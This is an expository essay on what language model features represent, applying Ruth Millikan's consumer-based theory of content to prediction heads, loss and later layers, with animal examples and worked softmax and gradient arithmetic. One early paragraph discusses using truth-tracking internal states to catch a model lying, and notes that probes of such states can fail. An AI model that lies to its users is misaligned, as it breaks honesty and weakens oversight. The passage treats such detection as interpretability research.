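# What language model features represent if content depends on their consumers

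## Features, prediction heads and the question of what features are about

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. As it processes a prompt, the model computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers, called features, that vary with what the prompt is about. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what features represent. One approach uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that the content of a representation depends on whatever uses it.

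A feature that is active whenever a prompt concerns Warsaw might be about the word "Warsaw". Its activity would then correlate with the word's appearance in the text, or with the likelihood that words such as "Vistula" and "Polish" will appear nearby. Content about tokens, words and their statistics is *textual content*, and it can involve more than a single word. Even if the feature is active when a prompt contains "the Polish capital" but not "Warsaw", it may still be only about which words tend to occur together.

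The feature might instead be about what the text says, which is *discourse content*. This includes the passage's subject, Warsaw, and what its author believes about Warsaw, whether or not those beliefs are true, so the passage could come from a novel set in an invented Warsaw or from a guidebook. The remaining possibility is that the feature is about the city itself. Content about things outside language, such as cities or rain, is *worldly content*.

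In most prompts the three kinds of content are true together, but when somebody is mistaken, some can be true while others are false. For example, a traveller might believe that her train has reached Warsaw when it has stopped in Kraków, and write home that Warsaw is quieter than she expected. When a model processes her letter, a feature that normally goes with a writer's being in Warsaw becomes active. The numbers inside the model are the same whichever content the feature has, but whether the feature is wrong depends on that content. If it has textual content, about the words likely to occur in such a letter, it is not in error. If it has the discourse content that the writer takes herself to be in Warsaw, it is correct. If it has the worldly content that the writer is in Warsaw, it is wrong.

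The difference matters in practice for people who hope to catch a model lying. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe one strategy, which is to find internal states that correspond to the truth of a statement and then look for mismatches between those states and the model's output. A feature about what people commonly write would work poorly for this, since a widely repeated falsehood would register as true.

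None of this settles whether language models understand anything or have experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models have internal states about the world, but explicitly decline to infer understanding or any other mental property from that. People easily confuse these questions, partly because a famous thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concerns understanding. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers, learns the statistical patterns in their signals, and eventually answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not understand the messages because it has never connected the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that representation is a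 different question but faces a similar challenge. Even if the octopus understands nothing, we can still ask whether some state of its brain is about coconuts or only about the signal.

### The parts of a language model

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It might split "statistical relationship" into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and at this point the vector is the same wherever the token occurs.

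The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at each position, gathers information from other positions in the text, and adds its results to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where this process lets the vector for "it" take up information about the class. By the last layers, the vector at the end of "The capital of Poland is" holds much more information than the identity of the word "is".

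Such a vector is a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in these activations that varies with some property and affects later computation. In the simplest case, a feature is more active the further the point lies along its direction. Early work on image networks looked for features in single artificial neurons, but many researchers now think a feature is typically spread over many neurons, which it shares with other features.

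Usage of "feature" varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses the word more strictly, for units that cannot be separated into simpler factors. Other writers use it for the thing in the input, so that the Golden Gate Bridge is itself a feature. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal pattern that represents something, and its content, which is what the pattern represents. In those terms, a feature is a vehicle, and the dispute about Warsaw is about its content.

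A pattern that varied with the topic but made no difference to anything downstream would not count as a feature. Grammatical number is a clear example of a feature. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the model had been using the information.

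The prediction head comes after the last layer and turns the final residual vector into a probability for every possible next token. After "To be or not to", for example, it might give most of the probability to "be". To produce a longer passage, the model adds one token to the text and repeats the procedure.

A training program sets the model's weights, the numbers that fix what each layer computes. It feeds the model existing text and compares the head's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is lower the more probability the model gave the actual token. The program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous corpus. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that the resulting performance depends in an almost law-like way on the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power.

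A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, often on human or automated judgements of its answers. In one common version, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the model's weights further. The first stage of training doesn't penalize a model for predicting a false sentence if that is what the author wrote, whereas in fine-tuning a reviewer may mark an answer down for being false.

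### Why correlation cannot choose

On a simple view, a feature represents whatever it carries information about. In the rough sense philosophers use here, one state carries information about another when the second causes the first or the two reliably occur together. A Warsaw feature seems to carry information about the city in this sense. People live in Warsaw, visit it and hear about it, and some write about it. Their writing enters the training text, which shapes the model's weights. A new prompt, whose author also had Warsaw in mind, then activates the feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, do not consider the length of this chain an objection, since people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, instruments and testimony. They concede that a language model's complete dependence on such intermediaries is a substantial difference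 from the biological case.

The feature carries information about the city, but also about other links in the chain, including the author's beliefs, the sentence on the page, the tokens, and the activations one layer earlier. Correlation alone does not determine which of these the feature is about.

Picking the strongest correlation is a poor way to decide what a feature represents. Williams observes that people constantly write about absent, past, merely possible and fictional things, so words are a loose guide to the presence of what they name. The feature would then correlate more closely with the text than with the city, so by this rule it would represent the text. But it correlates even more closely with the previous layer's activations, so the same rule would pick those instead. The rule also gives absurd results for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room is in a state that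 correlates more closely with the firing of cells in her retina than with the chair, yet she sees the chair, which is why she can walk over and sit on it.

The chair example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), where it illustrates the problem of distal content, which is to explain how a representation can be about a distant thing when nearer things carry the information about it. The problem also arises for very simple creatures. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so steer them down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can live. The philosopher Fred Dretske noticed that it is equally plausible to say the magnets' function is to indicate the sediment or to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

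Resemblance between a model's activations and the world does not settle what the model's features are about either. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with a standard coordinate system for colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. This could be evidence that the models have features about colours, but Williams offers another explanation. The statistics of colour words may mirror the relations among the colours, so a model that used only those statistics would match the colours as a side effect.

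Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that read some property off a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had supposedly learned to identify true statements, and found that they did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Millière and Buckner suggest that such probes had learned a superficial property that correlates with truth, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Experiments that alter a feature and measure the effect on the output are an improvement on probes, because they test whether the model uses the feature at all. But an experimenter would expect suppressing the Warsaw feature to lower the probability of "Warsaw" under any of the three candidates, so that result can't decide between them.

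### Room for error

Correlation also leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose that a representation stands for whatever causes it, and that Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox caused her state, states of this type must be about small foxes too. Their content becomes "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another alternative to the content. The Warsaw feature would have the same problem. If a prompt about the town council of Warsaw, Indiana, activated the feature, it would be about either Warsaw and could not have misfired. A state that can never be wrong is merely an effect of its causes, like a footprint. A theory of content therefore needs a standard that a particular activation can fail to meet. Naturalistic theories typically take that standard from the state's function,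 which is what a history of selection or learning has fitted it to do.

### What the user of a feature needs

In Millikan's version of this idea, a representation's content depends on its consumer, the mechanism that uses the representation to do its own job. The consumer can succeed in its usual way only if certain conditions hold when the representation occurs. The representation may correlate with many other things, but only those conditions are its content.

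This handles the chair example well, because the mechanisms that guide a person across a room and into a seat succeed only if a chair is there. A pattern of retinal firing is not enough, since it can't support the person's weight.

The result is less welcome for a language model. The immediate consumers of the Warsaw feature are later layers of the model and finally the prediction head, whose output is scored in training only by how well it fits the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news travels slowly, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained does the same. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but if its task is to predict text, it does as well as it ever did, because what people write has hardly changed. On the second description, the consumer needs a fact about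 writing. The theory then seems to make the feature about text rather than about Poland's capital, even though it made visual content about the chair rather than the retina.

Millière and Buckner agree that, on the face of it, next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective to give internal states the function of tracking the world. But they warn against concluding that a trained model only predicts because training rewards only prediction, since the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe how it works. Williams allows that a base model might find the likely next word by starting from the real relations between countries and capitals, then changing its answer when the prompt seems to be written by somebody bad at geography. The example also gives some support to the discourse candidate, because it is easier to predict what a badly informed author will write with some record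 of what that author believes.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that language models can have states about the world without cameras or bodies, provided that those states carry information about the world and were selected for carrying it. Its most straightforward argument relies on fine-tuning, where judgements of factual accuracy enter the training. The case is harder for a base model, and depends on whether an explanation of the prediction head's success can end with the statistics of text or must also mention the city.

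## How consumers fix content in Millikan's theory

Any explanation of a mechanism's success has to stop somewhere, and in Millikan's theory the point where it stops determines what a representation's content is. She set out the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), condensed it in "Biosemantics" (1989) and developed it further in *Varieties of Meaning* (2004). The theory starts with a general account of what biological things are for and introduces representation afterwards.

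### Proper functions and Normal explanations

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why hearts exist, because animals whose hearts pumped well lived to pass hearts on to their offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function. The simplest version of the idea, in Millikan's (2014) *The Language–Thought Partnership*, is that an item's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that helps explain why they were copied, and so why the item exists.

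An item's function in this sense is determined by its history, so a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. An item may also perform its function very rarely. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) gives the example of a sperm's tail, which is for swimming to an ovum, although very few sperm reach one. Those few were the only sperm to have descendants, so their reaching an ovum explains why sperm have tails.

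The main example in that article is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, as well as pebbles, midges and distant birds. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about eight metres per second, so a simple formula gives the turn a male needs to intercept one. The turn equals the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. For an image 60 degrees off centre that moves at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives a turn of 130 degrees. The male has a mechanism that spread through the species partly because it made earlier males' turns fit this formula. He almost certainly doesn't calculate with an inner copy of it.

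Millikan calls the formula a proximal rule because it concerns the fly's own retina. He follows it as a means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it." Following both rules is among his biological purposes. He chases everything that casts a small moving image far more reliably than he catches females, but doing so is not one of his purposes, because chasing birds never produced young hoverflies.

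History also determines the standard way to succeed. Most of a male hoverfly's ancestors' successes came about through the workings of eye, nerve and muscle. A Normal explanation describes that route, and Normal conditions are the circumstances it mentions, such as females that fly at the usual speed. If a gust of wind happens to spin a male to the correct angle, he is on the right course, but he didn't get there by the Normal route. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". For example, the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm, even though it is very uncommon.

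A good explanation of past success also leaves out details that didn't contribute to it. Suppose that, by chance, no male had ever encountered a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. All the past successes would then also fit a rule that the male follows the formula except at those speeds, when he stays put. Millikan denies that the mechanism is for following this rule, because the exception never helped a male to catch anything, just as the redness of a red, fur-lined coat does nothing to keep its wearer warm. The same reasoning matters for content because the past uses of any representation fit many rules, and the theory has to select the one that explains why those uses succeeded.

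An item can have a function that evolution didn't favour directly. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes derived proper functions, which items acquire from the functions of the devices that produce them. Rats, for example, have an inborn mechanism that makes them avoid any taste they encountered shortly before falling ill. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill, avoiding the taste of soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has eaten soap before. This is so even if an infection caused the illness and soap is harmless to rats. A learned state can therefore have an entirely new function, which may do the animal no good.

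### Producers, consumers and the mapping rule

A representation has a producer, the mechanism that makes it, as well as a consumer. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. Within one animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a mechanism that controls movement. When animals communicate, the producer and consumer are whole organisms.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* describes a simple case of communication, the three alarm calls of Kenya's vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. Papineau takes the responses to determine what the calls represent, so each call is true in the circumstance where the response to it would help the monkey survive. Running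 up a tree, for example, is a good response to a leopard but a poor one to an eagle.

The calls form a set, and each member goes with a different danger. Millikan requires every representation to belong to a set of this kind, with a mapping rule that systematically assigns a state of affairs to each member. This helps keep background conditions out of the content. A monkey needs oxygen to climb a tree, but it needs oxygen just as much when it looks up for an eagle. Since the need for oxygen doesn't vary with the call, none of the calls is about oxygen.

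These parts together give a rule for the content of a descriptive representation, which is one whose job is to fit how things are. A representation R has the content that p if:

1. R belongs to a set of related representations that a producer makes for a consumer, and selection or learning has adapted the producer and the consumer to each other.
2. The consumer has a proper function that it performs by responding differently to different members of the set.
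3. The most proximate Normal explanation of how past consumers performed that function mentions that members of the set corresponded to states of affairs according to a certain mapping rule.
4. That mapping rule assigns p to R.

The state of affairs p is also the consumer's success condition, because the consumer can't perform its function in the Normal way unless p obtains. "Most proximate" is Millikan's term, and an example makes its meaning clearer.

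### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance. She runs in a straight line while shaking her body, circles back and runs again. On the vertical comb, the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun as seen from the hive. The run is longer when the food is further away. Other bees follow the dance and then fly out.

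The producer consists of the mechanisms in the dancer that turn her journey into a dance, and the consumer of those in the other bees that turn the dance into a flight. Bees have the consumer mechanisms because the flights they guided in the past brought back nectar, which fed the colonies that passed the mechanisms on. The consumer's function is therefore to get bees to nectar.

The next step is to explain how those flights succeeded when they did. The bees needed working wings and breathable air regardless of the dance. But where they flew varied with the dance, and they collected nectar only if there was nectar there. An explanation of their success must therefore mention a correspondence between dances and the locations of nectar.

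For simplicity, suppose that each second of waggling corresponds to one kilometre of distance. The mapping rule pairs a dance whose run points *a* degrees to the right of vertical and lasts *s* seconds with the state of affairs that there is nectar, at the time of the dance, *s* kilometres from the hive and *a* degrees to the right of the sun. A one-second run at 40 degrees maps to nectar one kilometre away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If the dancer tilts her run by another 20 degrees, the corresponding place moves 20 degrees round a circle centred on the hive. If she keeps the angle and doubles the duration of the run, the place moves straight outwards to two kilometres.

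Changes in the dance thus correspond to changes in the nectar's location in the same way across the whole set of dances. Millikan extends the idea to sentences, where replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" corresponds to replacing one object with another in the state of affairs. This kind of correspondence also gives content to new cases, so a dance with a new combination of angle and length still maps to a definite place.

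The correspondence is a kind of structural resemblance, and resemblance alone did not settle what a model's activations for colour words were about. The bees' case differs because the correspondence explains the consumers' past successes. Dances probably resemble many other things in structure, including the pattern of the dancer's own muscle contractions, but that resemblance does not explain how the consumers found nectar.

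The rule also allows for error. Suppose that a farmer mows the meadow while the dancer is on her way home. She remembers the flowers accurately, and all the bees' mechanisms work properly. The other bees fly to the place her dance indicates and find cut grass. The dance was false because its content is that there is nectar at that place, and there is none.

### A signal that is usually false

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The full signal is the splash together with its time and place, and it maps to danger at that time and place. Diving can benefit beavers even if most splashes are false alarms. They might slap their tails at falling branches and passing canoes, so that only one splash in twenty coincides with a predator. If a needless dive loses one unit of feeding time and an escape from a predator is worth a hundred,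 a beaver that always dives loses 19 units and gains 100 over twenty splashes. With these invented figures, diving would be worthwhile as long as more than about one splash in a hundred was a true alarm.

A beaver's splash would still mean danger even if it were false 95 per cent of the time. Only the dives that saved beavers from predators explain why beavers dive at a splash. If content depended on the most frequent cause, the splash would be about branches. Such frequent error is a problem for some theories that base content on information. Dretske's strict notion of indication required the indicated condition to have a probability of one, given suitable background conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory requires only that the correspondence held often enough for the consumers to benefit from it.

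### Choosing a link in the causal chain

A chain of causes connects the flowers to the flight of the watching bees, and it includes the dancer's senses, her memory and her movements on the comb. The dance correlates more closely with her memory than with the nectar, as the mown meadow shows. But the watchers need the dance to match the nectar's location, whether or not it matches her memory. They would still find the nectar if she misremembered the meadow and then, through a second mistake, danced in the right direction. The links inside the dancer matter only as the usual means by which dances come to correspond to nectar. The theory thus avoids content that is too near, as it did with the chair and the retina.

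Content could also extend too far along the chain of causes and effects. The nectar is in the meadow because it rained last week, and the colony survives the winter because of the nectar. The expression "most proximate Normal explanation" is meant to keep both the rain and the winter out of the content. The most proximate explanation includes only the conditions that directly account for the consumer's performance. It leaves out the rain because it doesn't cover how those conditions came about. If a gardener had watered the flowers instead, the flight would have succeeded in the same way. It also leaves out the winter, because it doesn't cover benefits beyond the performance. Millikan applies the expression to the hoverfly when she writes that the most proximate Normal explanation of his turning mechanism would mention only the rule about catching females, and not the rule of darting after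 everything.

Critics doubt that this is enough. The philosopher Karen Neander observes that chasing a female contributed to later generations only if she was fertile, she lived to lay eggs, and the eggs hatched into fertile offspring. If every such condition belongs to the content, a male misrepresents a female when he chases one that is infertile or about to be eaten by a bat. A defender can answer that the chase is for catching females, and that fertility only explains why catching them produces offspring. But selection favoured catching females because it produced offspring, so the defender needs a reason to stop the explanation at catching.

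Papineau proposes considering only a consumer's specific function, the job it does on its own rather than together with other systems. Bergman (2021) replies in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that if no other system in a frog is responsible for avoiding poisonous insects, it is unclear why the consumer's specific function should be to catch insects rather than to catch non-poisonous ones.

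Millikan's own answer, from 2004, is that a representation can have a highly specific content only if its producer responds to nearby signs that carry information about that specific condition. Nothing that reaches the male's eye distinguishes a fertile female from an infertile one, so fertility is not part of the content. The philosopher Manolo Martínez disputes this and argues that producers can generally detect such conditions in the relevant sense of "detect". Millikan's answer also makes content depend partly on the producer. Many readers had taken her to hold that the consumer alone determines content. She rejects that interpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether her answer departs from her original view.

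### Describing and directing

The content rule above covers only representations that describe. A slip of paper that reads "bread, milk, eggs" can be a shopping list or an inventory of a shopping bag. If the bag contains no eggs, the shopper should add eggs to the bag if the slip is a shopping list, or cross them off the slip if it is an inventory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) calls a representation directive if the world is supposed to match it, and descriptive if it is supposed to match the world. The content of a directive representation is the state of affairs that its consumer has the function of bringing about.

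Millikan proposes that some representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee dance is an example. It describes where the nectar is and directs the other bees to fly there, and they don't need to combine a belief about nectar with a separate desire for it. The beaver's splash similarly describes a danger and directs other beavers to dive.

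A purely descriptive representation is less immediately useful, because it doesn't affect behaviour until it combines with a goal, but it is more flexible. An animal that represents a lake as being to the north can use that information both when it is thirsty and when it needs a dry route.

### One representation with many consumers

In Millikan's theory, a representation can have multiple consumers with different tasks. One mechanism might use the stored fact about the lake to guide the animal to drink, another to guide it to fish, and a third to plan its route on dry land. The drinking mechanism succeeds only if the water is drinkable, and the fishing mechanism only if there are fish. The route planner succeeds if there is water in the way, whether or not it is drinkable or contains fish.

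Millikan's method of identifying functions from history suggests how to treat this case. In the rat example, Millikan identifies the purpose of the inborn mechanism by asking what ancestral rats had in common on the occasions when the mechanism helped them. Applying this method to several consumers means looking for a condition that helps explain all of their successes. In this case, the condition is that there is a lake to the north. The presence of fish doesn't help explain why the animal kept its feet dry. "Something large to the north" is too general, because it would not explain how the animal got a drink.

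On this approach, the number of consumers can affect content. If the drinking mechanism were the only consumer, the representation might mean that there is drinkable water to the north. Adding the route planner removes "drinkable", leaving only that there is water to the north. Where consumers have no suitable condition in common, the method gives no single answer, and one might say the representation has a different content for each of them. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, sees nothing incoherent in a single vehicle having several contents and cites a later work by Millikan as a precedent.

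### Must a representation carry information?

When bees find nectar after following a dance, the dance's accuracy seems to explain their success. In "Consumers Need Information" (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that Millikan's theory can't account for explanations like this. On her theory, a dance is accurate if the condition for its successful use holds when it occurs. Saying that the flight succeeded because the dance was accurate then looks like saying that it succeeded because the condition for success held, which is nearly circular.

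Shea's remedy is an input condition, which requires a simple representation to carry correlational information about its content. This means roughly that the content is more likely to hold when the representation occurs than when it doesn't. Beaver splashes that are false 19 times out of 20 can meet this condition, as long as predators are near on fewer than one in 20 of the occasions when no beaver splashes. Shea and Millikan therefore disagree about whether the definition of content should include any connection between a representation and its causes, not about whether representations must be reliable.

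Millikan replied in the same issue of the journal that the definition doesn't need natural information. She agrees that information helps explain the input to simple representational systems, though she prefers her own notion of "locally recurrent" natural information. On this notion, a certain footprint can be a sign of deer in a forest where only deer make such prints, even if another animal makes the same print elsewhere. But explaining why behaviour succeeds when a representation is true is a separate task, and she holds that it doesn't require mentioning natural information. The position of the nectar and the way the bees respond to the dance are enough to explain why the bees found the nectar, however the dance came about.

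Millikan had made a similar argument earlier, in *Varieties of Meaning*. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, she faults Dretske for supposing that producers have the purpose of making natural signs. In her view, producers make natural signs when they perform their functions by their normal mechanisms.

Millikan's reply to the charge of circularity is fairly convincing. The explanation isn't empty, because whether there is nectar in the meadow doesn't depend on today's flight, and past flights made it the content of the dance. The reply is harder to reconcile with what she said about fertile females and healthy prey, where she used the information available to the producer to rule out contents that were too specific. If that information helps determine whether the content is "a female" or "a fertile female", it does more than explain how true representations come about. This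 makes it harder for her to deny that information helps fix content, though she can still consistently deny that it helps explain success.

### The kimu and the snorf

Paul Pietroski (1992) objects that the consumer's benefit can be too remote to be what a representation is about. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu on the hill escape them.

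Pietroski thinks B obviously means that there is something red. By Millikan's rule, B means that a place is free of snorf, because the absence of snorf explains how going where B led helped earlier kimu. The rule also implies that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly run to join them. A present-day kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one up close.

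Millikan accepts that, on her theory, B means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. She replies that the properties a representation is about can differ from the properties that cause it. A food's nutritiousness is invisible, so it can't cause a state in a tortoise's visual system, and she asks how a tortoise could think that there is food in a certain direction except through a state caused by other properties. Carolyn Price defends the same verdict by arguing that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than a desire to see red. One can answer that wanting to see something red is reason enough, or that content doesn't have to make an animal's behaviour reasonable.

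Both sides predict that the kimu will run to the flag and disagree only about whether it has made a mistake, so the flag test doesn't settle the dispute. It confirms that red triggers B, which Millikan never denied. Her answer to the problem of overly specific contents doesn't help Pietroski either. If red things in the kimu's surroundings were usually on snorf-free hilltops, then red carried local information about the absence of snorf, and the producer responded to that information.

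Millikan's theory faces a more serious difficulty from the science of perception. Standard theories of vision hold that the visual system represents the surface features of objects, such as colour and shape, before it represents their deeper and more useful properties. Neander and Peter Schulte argue that Millikan's theory conflicts with this in simple cases, because it implies that the perceptual state represents only the useful property. On Neander's own theory, a perceptual state represents what it has the function of responding to, so B represents red.

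The verdict on the kimu also depends on B having only one use. Suppose the kimu later also used B to pick ripe red berries. Neither the absence of snorf nor the ripeness of berries would explain both how they escaped snorf and how they found berries, but the presence of something red would figure in a longer explanation of both. If content follows what the explanations share, further uses of B would tend to bring its content back towards its cause.

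### Whether leftover indeterminacy matters

Bergman thinks the search for a single correct content in such cases may be misguided. His 2021 paper arranges the candidates in a series, where an animal tracks each one in order to track the next. A frog tracks small dark moving objects in order to track flies, and flies in order to track food. Neander calls the candidates near the perceptible end of the series low contents, and those near the benefit high contents. Martínez points out that a low content makes a representation more likely to be true when it occurs, while a high content makes a true one more valuable to the animal. Millikan prefers high contents and Neander low ones. A basic version of the theory doesn't single out one content, because every candidate in the series is part of the full explanation of past success.

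Bergman argues that a theorist can accept this indeterminacy as real in simple representations. "Tall" and "bald" have no sharp boundaries, and nobody rejects a theory of meaning for failing to supply them. He also observes that specialists disagree about which answer a successful theory should give for the frog, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. This argument is weaker than the comparison with vagueness, since specialists might disagree because nobody has reliable intuitions about the inner states of frogs. He adds that the indeterminacy needn't spread to human beliefs, because beliefs take part in inferences, which allows even a simple version of the theory to give them determinate contents.

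In his 2024 paper on how much indeterminacy is acceptable, Bergman proposes to judge an indeterminate theory by the same tests as any other theory of content. It should account for how people attribute contents, including their disagreements. It should also let content play its theoretical roles, which include setting a standard that a representation can fail to meet, making sense of the behaviour the representation leads to, and indicating how things are. He argues that indeterminate versions of Millikan's kind of theory can pass these tests, since a representation can have several candidate contents without having every possible content. But he now concludes that vagueness is most likely a different kind of phenomenon from indeterminacy of content, so comparing the two no longer gives much support to the 2021 argument, which relied heavily on that comparison.

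Indeterminacy is easiest to tolerate when the candidate contents are either all true or all false. When a female passes the hoverfly, it makes no practical difference whether his inner state is about a female or about a small moving object. But when a pebble passes, the state is correct on one candidate and wrong on the other, and the theory doesn't settle whether he has made a mistake. The same problem would arise with the Warsaw feature and the mistaken traveller's letter if the content rule allowed both textual and worldly content.

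## What reads a feature inside a language model

To apply Millikan's rule to a feature, we have to find its consumer. The consumer of a honeybee's dance is easy to identify because the dancer and the bees that follow her are separate animals. In a language model, a feature's producer and consumer are parts of the same network, and a part that uses one feature often produces another. The obvious candidates for the consumer are the prediction head, the loss and the later layers. They are easy to confuse, but the arithmetic of a single prediction shows how they differ.

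### From a vector to a prediction

The prediction head starts from h, the residual vector that the last layer leaves at the end of the prompt, and computes:

z = W_U · norm(h)

p = softmax(z)

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size. W_U is a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies a token's row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's logit, a score that can be any number. Softmax then turns the logits, z, into probabilities, p. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

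In training there is one more step, which uses the natural logarithm:

loss = −log p(actual token)

The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of one, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose that the vocabulary contained only the tokens "Warsaw", "Kraków" and "Gdańsk", and that a prompt produced the logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now suppose that a feature becomes active and adds 1 to the logit for "Warsaw", adds nothing for "Kraków" and subtracts 1 for "Gdańsk". (This ignores the rescaling, which would slightly change the other contributions too.) The logits become 3, 1 and −1, and the probability of "Warsaw" rises to 0.867. Whether this lowers the loss depends on how the text actually continues:

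| Actual next token | Loss without the feature | Loss with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Kraków" | 1.41 | 2.14 |
| "Gdańsk" | 2.41 | 4.14 |

The feature lowers the loss by about a quarter of a unit when "Warsaw" follows and raises it by about 1.7 units when "Gdańsk" follows. If those were the only two continuations, the feature would lower the average loss only if "Gdańsk" followed fewer than about 13 times in 100. The beaver's tail splash was worth heeding even with 19 false alarms in 20, because a needless dive does so little harm. But the loss rises more when the feature favours the wrong token than it falls when the feature favours the right one, so a feature that strongly favours one token lowers the average loss only if that token usually follows.

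The training program next calculates how the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. The result is the gradient, which for the logits equals p − y, where y is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. With the original logits, if "Warsaw" follows, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). A negative number means raising that logit would lower the loss, so the program changes the weights to raise the logit for "Warsaw" and lower the other two. If "Gdańsk" follows, the gradient is (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), a larger correction because the model had given "Gdańsk" so little probability.

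The program then works backwards through the layers and calculates a gradient for every weight, including the weights that produced the feature many layers earlier. To calculate whether the feature should be stronger or weaker, it multiplies the gradient on each logit by the feature's effect on that logit and adds the results. If "Warsaw" follows, the sum is −0.335 − 0.090, or −0.425, so the program strengthens the feature. If "Gdańsk" follows, the sum is 0.665 + 0.910, or 1.575, so the program weakens the feature by nearly four times as much.

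### The head, the loss and the layers in between

A component reads a feature if it takes the residual vector as input and its output depends on how active the feature is. The component multiplies the vector by its weights, and the feature's activity makes the result larger or smaller, so reading in this sense requires no understanding.

The prediction head reads features whenever the model runs, both in training and in use. The loss is a formula outside the model that the training program evaluates. When a user types a question into a chatbot, there is no actual next token to compare with the prediction, so nothing computes a loss. Even in training, the formula takes only the probabilities and the actual token as inputs, so two models with entirely different features would have the same loss if they gave the actual token the same probability.

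Most of the reading happens before the prediction head. Each layer contains a feed-forward network and several attention heads, which are unrelated to the prediction head. An attention head brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, in amounts that depend on the vectors at both positions. The feed-forward network works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons multiplies the vector by a set of weights and adds its own output vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. In a model with 60 layers, a feature that appears in layer 20 has 40 layers of possible readers before the prediction head.

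Some evidence suggests that these layers are the main readers of features in the middle of a model. Researchers can apply the prediction head directly to a vector from an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. This should produce sensible tokens if the head is the main reader of such vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the logit lens works well in the last several layers but becomes unreliable in earlier ones. The paper uses a modified version, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an intermediate vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. The estimate is an average over a thousand prompts.

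In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crookedly hung painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to produce. So at that position, the last layers had put the vector into a form the prediction head could use, and the fruit had no visible effect on the output.

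### Why the loss is not a consumer

Training is meant to lower the loss, so the loss might seem to be the consumer. If it were, a feature would presumably be about the next token, because the loss depends only on which token follows and how probable the model made it.

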